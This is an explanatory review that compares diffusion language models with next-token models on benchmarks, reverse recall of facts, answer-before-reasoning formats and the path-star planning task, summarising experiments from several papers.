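The matched training runs used small models that cannot write substantial programs or solve competition mathematics, so the runs do not show whether such abilities depend on next-token prediction. Larger diffusion models have some of these abilities, but their developers were trying to build good models rather than run controlled experiments, so the comparisons with next-token models are not closely matched.

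| Model | Released | Origin | Parameters | Next-token models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2025 | Native, 2.3 trillion tokens | 8 billion | LLaMA3 8B | Ahead on 8 of 15 tests before instruction training |
| LLaDA2.0-flash | 2025 | Converted from Ling-flash-2.0 | 100 billion | Ling-flash-2.0 | Ahead by one point on average over 47 tests |
| iLLaDA | June 2026 | Native, 12 trillion tokens | 8 billion | Qwen2.5 7B | About level before instruction training, ten points behind after it |
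| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Converted from Gemma 4 | 25 billion | Gemma 4 26B | Behind on all 20 tests in its technical report |
| Mercury 3 | October 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash | Ahead across a range of tests |

### The native models

Meta trained LLaMA3 8B, a next-token model, on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as were used for the diffusion model LLaDA. Nie and colleagues still found that the two scored about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (65.9 for LLaDA, 65.4 for LLaMA3). LLaDA scored much higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems (70.7 to 53.1), and led by about 19 points on two Chinese exams. It scored lower on MBPP, a set of short programming problems (38.2 to 47.4), and trailed by five to eight points on several tests of reasoning and common sense. Nie and colleagues attribute LLaDA's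 strengths and weaknesses to differences in training data, but nobody can check this because Meta has not published its data.

The LLaDA team also ran a better-controlled comparison, training next-token models on LLaDA's own data. The two kinds of model had the same architecture at one billion parameters and slightly different ones at larger sizes. With equal computation, up to nearly 10²³ operations, the diffusion models did about as well overall on six tasks, somewhat better on MMLU and GSM8K and worse on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. This is surprisingly good for an objective that needs so much more computation to reach the same loss, though loss is only a rough guide to performance on tasks. The guidance technique from the team's earlier work, which they used when scoring answers by likelihood, may also have helped.

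The table compares iLLaDA, LLaDA's successor, with Qwen2.5 7B, using the scores that Nie, Min and colleagues report. "Base" models have only been pretrained, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

| Type of task | Test | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA instruct | Qwen2.5 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
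| | MMLU-Pro | – | – | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| | MMLU-Redux | – | – | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.3 | 63.9 | – | – |
| | ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 51.5 | – | – |
| | HellaSwag | 76.6 | 79.0 | – | – |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| | MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| Code | HumanEval | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| | MBPP | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |

The base models' near-equal averages, 63.9 and 63.3, depend on whose measurements of Qwen2.5 one uses. The Qwen2.5 scores used here come from the developers of Dream. The LLaDA paper had instead quoted scores that Qwen's developers published, some obtained with more examples in the prompt. Those scores average 69.6 on the same eight tests, and against them iLLaDA would lead only on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, by less than a point each. Neither set of scores is wrong, but the testing procedure alone changes Qwen2.5's average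 by about six points, much more than the 0.6-point lead.

After instruction training, most of the gap is in maths and code. Qwen2.5 gained 34 points on MATH and 28 on HumanEval, while iLLaDA gained 18 and 16. This fits the developers' suggestion that iLLaDA lacks reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. That would not explain the whole gap in code, because iLLaDA was already about six points behind on code before instruction training.

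### The converted models

In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted two Ling next-token models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, into diffusion models. A next-token model is a block diffusion model with one-token blocks, so they enlarged the blocks in steps from 1 to 4,096 tokens. They trained at that size on a large body of text, then shrank the blocks to 32 tokens for the finished models. The table averages their results for the 100-billion-parameter model by ability.

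| Ability | Number of tests | LLaDA2.0-flash | Ling-flash-2.0 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Code | 13 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| Tool calls and following instructions | 4 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 65.4 |

Ling's lead in mathematics comes from a single test, HARDMath2, on which it scored 23.7 and LLaDA2.0 scored 4.3. Without that test, the two averages are 80.4 and 80.3. LLaDA2.0's largest lead is in calling tools, where a model must name a function and fill in its arguments in a strict format. But LLaDA2.0 started from Ling's base model and had its own instruction training, so either the new instruction data or the new objective could explain this lead.

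Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by converting Gemma 4, a finished assistant, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network (here 3.8 of 25.2 billion parameters) processes each token. It uses uniform-state diffusion, which corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks, and it works on blocks of 256 tokens. It generates about 1,479 tokens per second on one processor, compared with 303 for an accelerated version of Gemma 4. It can still generate one token at a time, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives its scores for both methods.

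| Type of task | Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| | AIME 2026 (school competition) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Code | HumanEval | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
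| | LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tool use | Tau2, average of three | 56.2 | 60.4 | 68.2 |

The middle column helps show where the losses come from, because DiffusionGemma uses the same parameters in both modes. On AIME, writing left to right recovers about four-fifths of the gap to Gemma 4, so most of the loss there comes from how the model generates its answer rather than from knowledge lost in conversion. On LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, it recovers less than a third of the gap. Shorter reasoning may account for some of the remaining gap. Averaged over seven tests, DiffusionGemma wrote 4,001 tokens per answer by diffusion and 5,184 left to right, while Gemma 4 wrote 7,207. However, NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* lists a higher score for DiffusionGemma (11.0%) than for Gemma 4 (8.7%) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

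### Mercury 3 and the strongest models

The most capable diffusion model is Mercury 3, which Inception released on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* compares it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, adds Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash. Mercury 3 outperforms all three on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times as fast, at more than 1,000 tokens per second.

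These are fast, inexpensive models, not the strongest that their developers sell. In *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, Hiner (2026) places Mercury 3 level with the low and middle tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and thinks that diffusion could reach the top tier within a year. Inception released its previous model, Mercury 2.5, in September 2026 and described it as comparable to an earlier generation of inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports in *Mercury 2.5* that the model scored 12 on an index of ten demanding tests, against a median of 13 for its class, and ran at seven times the median speed. Diffusion models therefore compete well with next-token models of similar price, but none has yet matched the strongest public models.

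Inception argues that the scaling laws behind next-token models also hold for diffusion, because Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and scores about three times as high on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that diffusion models keep improving as they get larger. But a scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with a given amount of computation, and the two Mercury models were released 20 months apart, so some of the gain may have come from better data and training methods.

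### Strengths and weaknesses by ability

The diffusion models' strengths and weaknesses mostly differ from one pair of models to the next, whereas the same ones should recur if the objective favoured some abilities over others. In mathematics, LLaDA was well ahead of LLaMA3, iLLaDA was level with Qwen2.5 before instruction training, and DiffusionGemma was well behind Gemma 4 on the harder tests. In code, both native models were behind, but LLaDA2.0 was ahead of Ling. Differences in broad knowledge were usually small, at five points or less on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro.

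Two tests of the same ability can give opposite results. The DiffusionGemma report also tested Mercury 2, which beat Gemma 4 in maths on AIME (91.7 to 88.3) and in code on LiveCodeBench (79.4 to 77.1). It lost to Gemma 4 on two unpublished Google tests of the same abilities, by 4.5 points in maths and 17 in code. Mercury 2 may have been trained on problems that resemble the public tests, or Google's tests may suit Google's models.

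Diffusion models' clearest weakness reported so far is in agent tasks, where a model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models and two next-token models, all with seven or eight billion parameters. The tests included 336 tasks in simulated homes, science laboratories and grid worlds, and 758 tasks that required tool calls, some of them over several turns of conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

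| Model | Simulated worlds | All tool-calling tasks | Tool calls over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (next-token) | 45.0 | 57.8 | 12.5 |
| Ministral 8B (next-token) | 31.8 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 7.5 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Dream 7B | 3.4 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 3.1 | 15.0 | 0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | 2.0 | 28.0 | 0 |

In the simulated worlds, the diffusion models often repeated a failed action three or more times in a row. In tool calling, most of them broke the required format more often than the next-token models did. Lu and colleagues attribute both failures to parallel decoding, which they think makes each step depend less on earlier ones. Better decoding methods raised Fast-dLLM's success rate on the household tasks from 3.3% to 10.4%, but most of the gap with the next-token models remained.

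The diffusion models clearly fail, but the reason is less certain. Qwen3-8B and Ministral are newer than LLaDA, which had only basic instruction training and no reinforcement learning. Dream's natural comparison is Qwen2.5 7B, the next-token model it came from, but Lu and colleagues did not test it. The small diffusion models could also use a long history well when they did not have to act on it. When Qwen3-8B worked from written summaries of its earlier steps, it completed 40.5% of the simulated tasks with LLaDA's summaries and 34.9% with its own.

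Larger diffusion models handle tools much better, so diffusion itself doesn't prevent a model from following a strict format. On BFCL, the benchmark from which Lu and colleagues drew their tool-calling tasks, Bie and colleagues report 70.9 for the smaller LLaDA2.0 and 70.1 for Qwen3-8B. The larger LLaDA2.0-flash scored 75.4, compared with 73.2 for Qwen3-30B and 67.6 for Ling.

Diffusion models may still find longer tasks harder. In Tau2, where the model plays a customer-service agent who must talk to a customer and use tools over many turns, DiffusionGemma trails Gemma 4 by 12 points. Writing left to right recovers about a third of that gap, so parallel decoding explains only part of it. Mercury 3 did better in a trial by one of its customers, TinyFish, which builds web agents. It completed half of 50 navigation tasks on live websites, significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The trial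 was small and used only one company's software, but it suggests that diffusion models can act over many steps.

### What parity does and does not imply

If an ability requires next-token prediction, no model can acquire it in any other way. A single model trained without it that has the ability therefore refutes the claim, even if other models are better at it. LLaDA and iLLaDA had no next-token training, but both learn from examples in a prompt, follow instructions and write short programs, and LLaDA can hold a conversation in several languages. iLLaDA's base model solves 82% of GSM8K problems, where a wrong step usually gives a wrong answer and guessing a number would almost never work.

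LLaDA's network learned only by filling in masks, though next-token models helped select its training text. Its developers used language models to filter the text and small next-token models to choose the mixture of sources. The result still counts against the claim that a network must predict next tokens to acquire these abilities.

The refutation covers only what native diffusion models have done so far. LLaDA and iLLaDA both have eight billion parameters, and neither can do the long, difficult work that the best next-token models now do. Such work could still require next-token prediction, but the present gap is weak evidence of that, because far more money and research have gone into next-token models. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA only once, without tuning its settings, and iLLaDA later did much better with the same objective. The matched training runs are better evidence of a real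 disadvantage than any gap between finished products.

Similar scores can also hide a disadvantage of diffusion models. iLLaDA came close to Qwen2.5 after training on two-thirds as many tokens, but its training text may have been better. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and developers have since learned to select better text. A next-token model trained on iLLaDA's data might have scored higher than both, so the result may not contradict the matched runs. Nie, Min and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little computation for a fully matched comparison.

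If a next-token model keeps an ability after conversion to a diffusion model, this shows that the ability can survive a change of objective, but not that diffusion could have taught it. DiffusionGemma scores 73.2% on graduate science questions, for example, but Gemma 4 had already learned most or all of the science. An ability that the original model lacked would be more informative, provided that the new training data could not explain it.

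Inception did not state in its announcement whether Mercury 3 was trained as a diffusion model from the start or converted from a next-token model, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. If it was not converted, it is evidence that next-token prediction is unnecessary for commercially competitive models as well as small ones. If it was converted, it adds little to what DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.0 had already shown.

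## Recalling facts in reverse and answering before reasoning

Models with similar benchmark scores can still make different mistakes, and critics blame next-token prediction for several specific ones. If next-token prediction causes a mistake, models trained with other objectives should not make it.

The best-studied example is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, the model scored 50.0% in the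 trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models didn't help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both orders.

The models easily answer the reverse question when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in the parameters. It also seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of celebrity-parent pairs, but when asked about those same parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training text rarely mentions the parent first.

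A next-token model that has learned the forward fact, from name to title, still contains the reverse answer. But it has not learned to produce the name from the title in one pass, so finding the answer would mean trying every known name in turn.

### Which tokens a model has to predict

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to which tokens the model is trained to predict, and from what context. On the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", next-token training rewards predicting the title from the name. The model also has to predict the name, but it does so before the title appears, so the loss doesn't reward predicting the name from the title.

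They tested this on artificial pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long, and on invented biographies in which the name came before the birth date. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

| Training | Key to value | Value to key | Birth date to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token prediction, also on reversed tokens | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked, fixed masking rate | 21 | 22 | – |
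| Masked, every masking rate | 100 | 100 | 68 |

Reversing the tokens fails because it also scrambles the name, turning "Uriah Hawthorne" into "Hawthorne Uriah". A fixed masking rate rarely hides a whole multi-token name, so the model can often complete the name from the visible part. Even in the last row, which is essentially masked diffusion, reverse recall of the biographies kept improving long after forward recall had reached 100%, so the reverse direction takes much more training.

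Changing the data can also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained next-token models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved reverse recall. This doesn't rule out the objective as a cause, because reversing a text changes what the model must predict from what, much as a new objective would. The curse comes from combining left-to-right prediction with text that states a fact in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even the whole internet contains many facts like this, because most facts are rare.

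An early comparison of existing models also suggested that the pretraining objective affects reverse recall. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which was pretrained to fill in blanked-out stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

### Reverse recall in large diffusion models

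Nie and colleagues ran a test at larger scale with LLaDA, the native diffusion model. They took 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, gave models one line from each pair, and asked for the next or previous line without any extra training.

| Model | Next line (%) | Previous line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA loses far less accuracy in reverse, but this is partly because its forward score is so low. It beats Qwen2.5 by only about 22 poems when asked for the previous line. The next-token models also score well above zero on that task, perhaps because people quote and discuss famous lines out of order.

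Fine-tuning on new facts gives a cleaner test, because the researchers control the direction in which each fact is stated. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained several models on facts in one direction and tested them in both directions. One of their two datasets links parents to children, and the other, T-REx, contains more varied relations.

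| Model | Parent to child, trained direction (%) | Reverse (%) | T-REx, trained direction (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 76.7 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | 62.0 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.9 | 0.5 | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 99.0 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

This is strong evidence that the objective matters. Dream began as Qwen2.5, yet it recalls many facts in reverse that Qwen2.5 cannot. The newer Qwen3.5, which its developers trained for reasoning, does no better than Qwen2.5. However, both diffusion models are still worse at recalling facts in reverse than forward.

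### Why masked training helps

Jeon and colleagues point out that random masking does not fully explain how models recall facts in reverse. Hiding the name in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" trains a model to predict the name from a title on its right. In "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is □", the title is on the left, so the model must somehow transfer what it learned from one word order to the other.

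They study a network with a single attention layer, in which the score for answer A at a hidden position $i$ is

$$z_i(A)=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y_{A,x_k}.$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly token B supports the answer A, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $k$. In most modern networks, word order affects the attention weights but not $Y$. Masked training on the forward sentence increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same number to answer the reverse question as long as enough attention goes to B. Left-to-right training on that sentence increases $Y_{B,A}$ but does not change $Y_{A,B}$.

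If this is right, reverse recall should depend on how the network encodes position. Jeon and colleagues trained three one-layer diffusion models on pairs of letters in one order, changing only the position encoding. All three scored at least 98% in the trained direction. In reverse, the model with learned absolute positions, which mix position into the stored evidence, scored 11.5%. The model with RoPE, which LLaDA and Dream use, scored 43.1%, and the model with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance, scored 99.8%. A one-layer next-token model scored zero in reverse. Masked training therefore makes reverse recall possible, but the architecture has a large effect on how well it works.

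The proofs apply only to the one-layer network, but Jeon and colleagues found the expected signs in LLaDA and Dream. For example, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose during forward-only training. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

### One fact or two entries

Reverse recall could mean that a model stores a single fact and can reach it from either end, or that it has learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. They used four benchmarks:

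- Simple Reversal has three-token statements about 1,000 entities and 20 relations.
- Nonsense Entities has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity reuses the invented people of Berglund and colleagues.
- Semantic Structure has a hierarchy of invented categories ("gruds are a type of abmes").

The training data included many facts in both directions, so that a model could learn that the relations were reversible, but it included each test fact in only one direction.

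Coda-Forno and colleagues compared plain next-token prediction with two alternatives. The first was ordinary masked language modelling. The second still used a next-token model but put a masked copy of each statement before the intact one, so the model predicted the hidden word after seeing the words that follow it. For Simple Reversal, they trained small models from scratch. For the other tasks, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) as the masked model and Gemma 3 (four billion) as the next-token model.

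| Benchmark | Masked model (%) | Next-token model with masked copies (%) | Either, if training never hides the source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Plain next-token prediction scored near zero on these benchmarks, and the overall pattern was the same on Semantic Structure. The last column supports Kitouni and colleagues' explanation. The source is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, so it is the answer to the reverse question. When the model never had to predict the source, reverse recall disappeared, even with bidirectional attention. On Simple Reversal, the masked model reliably succeeded only when training hid both the source and the target. A fixed masking rate of 15% failed on names of several tokens in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments, but BERT's result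 on the celebrities shows that it doesn't always fail on such names.

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B" without ever hiding B, then asked it to complete "A >". It scored zero. Learning to use B to predict the hidden words had not taught the model to produce B.

The models had learned more than an association between A and B. They never answered with A when the test put B in the wrong role. For example, models trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" did not answer "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

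Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared record of each fact by comparing the network's internal vectors for the fact and its reverse. The two vectors were far apart in both kinds of model. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the differences between vectors. If the network reversed facts by some standard operation, the probe should recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. In the next-token model with masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the masked model, the probe mostly confused it with the difference between two facts about the same source.

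Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. Their evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They took the vectors from the point where the network produces its answer, and the answers differ (B in one direction, A in the other), so we would expect some distance between the vectors even if both directions drew on the same entry. A linear probe would also miss a more complicated way of reversing facts.

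Separate entries fit Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are different numbers and masked training increases both. The link from B to A carries over between word orders, but the model still has to learn it separately from the link from A to B.

Experiments on editing facts in LLaDA and Dream support the same conclusion. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the first attention layer combines the wording of the relation with whichever entity is visible, and that the next few layers use that combination to retrieve the fact. A question about the composer therefore starts from a different internal state than a question about the composition. Editing a fact in the forward direction only did not change accuracy on reverse questions.

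| Edit | LLaDA, reverse questions (%) | Dream, reverse questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| Forward only | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Both, fitted to many masked versions of the sentence | 63.2 | 83.6 |

Bidirectional attention lets a diffusion model use a reverse link, but the model must first learn that link. It normally does so during masked pretraining, which hides each entity in turn.

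### The binding explanation

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that new objectives and reversed data don't address the underlying problem. On their account, a transformer fails to link its representation of an entity that appears in the input with its representation of the same entity as a prediction. They also argue that learning about one entity interferes with learning about another when their names overlap.

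Their best evidence is that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn to reverse facts when each entity has its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models were trained on both directions of the facts for one group of entities and on only one direction for another. On the directions left out of training, they had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. A score of 1 means the right answer always ranked first, and always ranking it second would give 0.5. When each entity instead had a two-token name whose tokens also appeared in other names, accuracy fell to zero.

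If this result is general, predicting from left to right is not enough to cause the curse. But the result conflicts with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding on Simple Reversal, where next-token prediction failed even though each entity was also a single token. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best checkpoint, which may explain the difference. Their loss also compared predictions with the entities' own vectors, which may have made it easier to connect the two roles.

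Wang and Sun then built a model in the style of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the internal representation of the next entity, using the other entities in the batch as wrong answers. The model learned to reverse facts with two-token names, but it did worse as the network got deeper or the names overlapped more. Adding memory layers that keep entities separate helped considerably. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the design depends on knowing in advance where each entity's representation is. The result shows that predicting representations can help with reversal, but not that a general-purpose JEPA would learn reversal from ordinary text.

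### Answering before reasoning

A different error appears when the required format puts the answer before the reasoning. A next-token model then has to commit to an answer before writing any of the steps, while a diffusion model can leave the answer masked and fill in the reasoning first. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 problems that require finding several numbers in a long passage and combining them with a formula.

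| Model and order of filling in tokens | Reasoning first (%) | Answer first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, left to right | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| LLaDA 8B, most confident token first | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA 8B, largest lead over the second choice first | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B, random order | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaDA 8B, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |

When the models had to answer before reasoning, Qwen2.5's score on GSM8K fell by 67 points and LLaDA's by only two. Dream's score fell by 46 points, although Dream, like LLaDA, can fill in tokens in any order. Yu and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity comes from Dream's next-token training. LLaDA had less accuracy to lose because it gained little from reasoning first, but its answer-first score was still about 55%, against 23% for Qwen2.5.

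Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's robustness to its low confidence in hard answers, which leads it to fill them in late. LLaDA completed the answer after about 10 of the 256 steps on the easiest problems, which only require adding three numbers, and after about 203 on the hardest.

This explanation covers only part of the result. On the two easiest levels, which make up 63% of the problems, LLaDA completed its answer within 13 steps on average, almost as early as when it had to write from left to right. On the hardest level, where it waited longest, it solved only one of 109 problems. Delaying the answer can therefore have helped mainly on the third level, which contains about a quarter of the problems. Even when LLaDA had to fill in the answer first, it scored 47.2%, well above Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that LLaDA makes a provisional prediction for every position at each step, so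 it may work out some of the reasoning internally before any of it appears in the text.

The advantage also has limits. LLaDA did worse with room for 256 tokens than with room for 64, and Qwen2.5 is far ahead when the format allows reasoning first. A next-token model can usually avoid the problem by reasoning in a draft and then writing the answer at the top of the final version.

### Errors on improbable answers

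*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicts another kind of error from the training objective. It argues that a model trained to predict text will do better when the correct output is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. In one of its tests, described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the messages were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable sequences of words, although the decoding rule was the same.

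The argument is Bayesian. A model's preference for an output depends on how well that output fits the input and on how common such text is. If the model applied the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit, and how common it was would not matter. But if the model decodes imperfectly, the right answer might fit the input only 100 times better than a wrong answer. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common as text, the model will prefer it by ten to one.

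This argument doesn't require the model to predict from left to right. An ideal masked diffusion model learns the same distribution over text as an ideal next-token model, so it should also be biased towards probable outputs. Autoregression may therefore not be the feature of training that causes this bias, despite the name "embers of autoregression". McCoy and colleagues themselves attribute a model's behavior to its training data and architecture as well as its training task.

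Nobody seems to have published this test for masked or diffusion models. It would be best to compare a native diffusion model with a next-token model trained on the same text, since a converted model might have inherited the bias. If both did equally badly on improbable answers, the likely cause would be learning the distribution of text, regardless of prediction order. If only the next-token model had the problem, left-to-right training would be the better explanation, provided that both models decoded probable sentences about equally well. Otherwise, the diffusion model might show less bias because it was better at the cipher. Having the diffusion model generate text in several orders would also help, because a bias that changed with the order would come at least partly from the generation procedure.

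## Planning tasks and training to predict several tokens ahead

A next-token model often has to answer a planning problem before reasoning about it, because the right first step depends on where the path has to end. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a very simple problem of this kind, the path-star task, and found that models trained by next-token prediction did no better than guessing.

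### The path-star task

Several paths, or arms, lead away from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. In this example, the start is 7 and the goal is 8.

```
      3 → 9 → 4
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      5 → 1 → 8
```

The model gets the graph as text, with the edges in random order followed by the start and the goal: "1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 5 1, 7 5, 3 9; from 7 to 8". The correct answer is "7 5 1 8". Only the step after 7 is difficult, since the path could go to 3 or 5. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. Since 1 leads to 8 and 5 leads to 1, the path must go through 5.

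Teacher forcing, which gives the model the true earlier tokens during training, makes every other step trivial.

| Answer so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 |
| 7 5 | 1 | Find the edge that starts at 5 |
| 7 5 1 | 8 | Find the edge that starts at 1 |

A network soon learns to predict the later nodes by looking up the next edge, and those nodes then provide almost no further training signal. The remaining signal comes from the node after the start, and predicting it requires the whole chain of backward steps. A network that gets all but one of those steps right still predicts the wrong node, so training doesn't reward partial progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

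The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent network Mamba on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose an arm at random, so with two arms they were right about half the time. When the researchers placed a model on a randomly chosen arm, it nearly always followed the arm to the end, whether or not that arm led to the goal.

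This problem differs from the compounding of errors. LeCun's argument assumes a model that predicts each token well but makes a mistake somewhere in a long output. Here, the model has never learned to make the one prediction the task depends on, so checking and backtracking during generation cannot recover the plan.

The failure comes from the training, not from writing left to right. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, and these models learned the task even though they still wrote one token at a time. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several tokens ahead but had them generate one token at a time with the ordinary next-token head. On graphs with two five-node arms, models trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% accuracy after training on 500,000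 examples. Models trained only on the next token stayed at 50% however much data they had.

### How general is the failure?

Small changes to the task can make it learnable by next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, hid some of the earlier nodes of the answer during training, or replaced them with random ones. If the model can't see the 5 in "7 5 1 8", it can't look up the edge from 5 to 1, so it has to find the 1 by working back from 8, which is also a step in finding the 5. Listing each arm's edges in order, though still mixed in with other arms' edges, also made small graphs learnable.

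Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". But the masking method worked less well as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five arms. Hiding earlier tokens also changes which tokens the model must use to predict each target, as it does in the reversal experiments. The result shows that a next-token model can learn to plan on these graphs, but not that ordinary next-token training is a good way to teach planning.

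The failure is complete only when every step but one is trivial. Huang and colleagues also tested a binary tree, where the path forks at every node, so looking up the next edge is never enough. Next-token models began to learn this task and improved with more data and parameters, although multi-token training still did better in most settings.

It is uncertain whether anything similar happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a novelist must decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, and that a next-token model might learn only to write plausible resolutions to arbitrary conflicts, but they did not test this. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler open-ended tasks, such as naming two siblings and then their parent. It is natural to choose the parent first, but next-token training rewards a model for guessing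 the second sibling from the first.

### Why predicting further ahead helps

When a multi-token model trains on the example, its ordinary head must predict 5 from "7", and a second head must predict 1. The second head doesn't see the 5, so it can't look up which number follows it, but the 1 is only one step back from the goal. Once the network has found the 1, it needs one more backward step to find the 5. Training the second head therefore rewards partial progress that next-token training does not reward.

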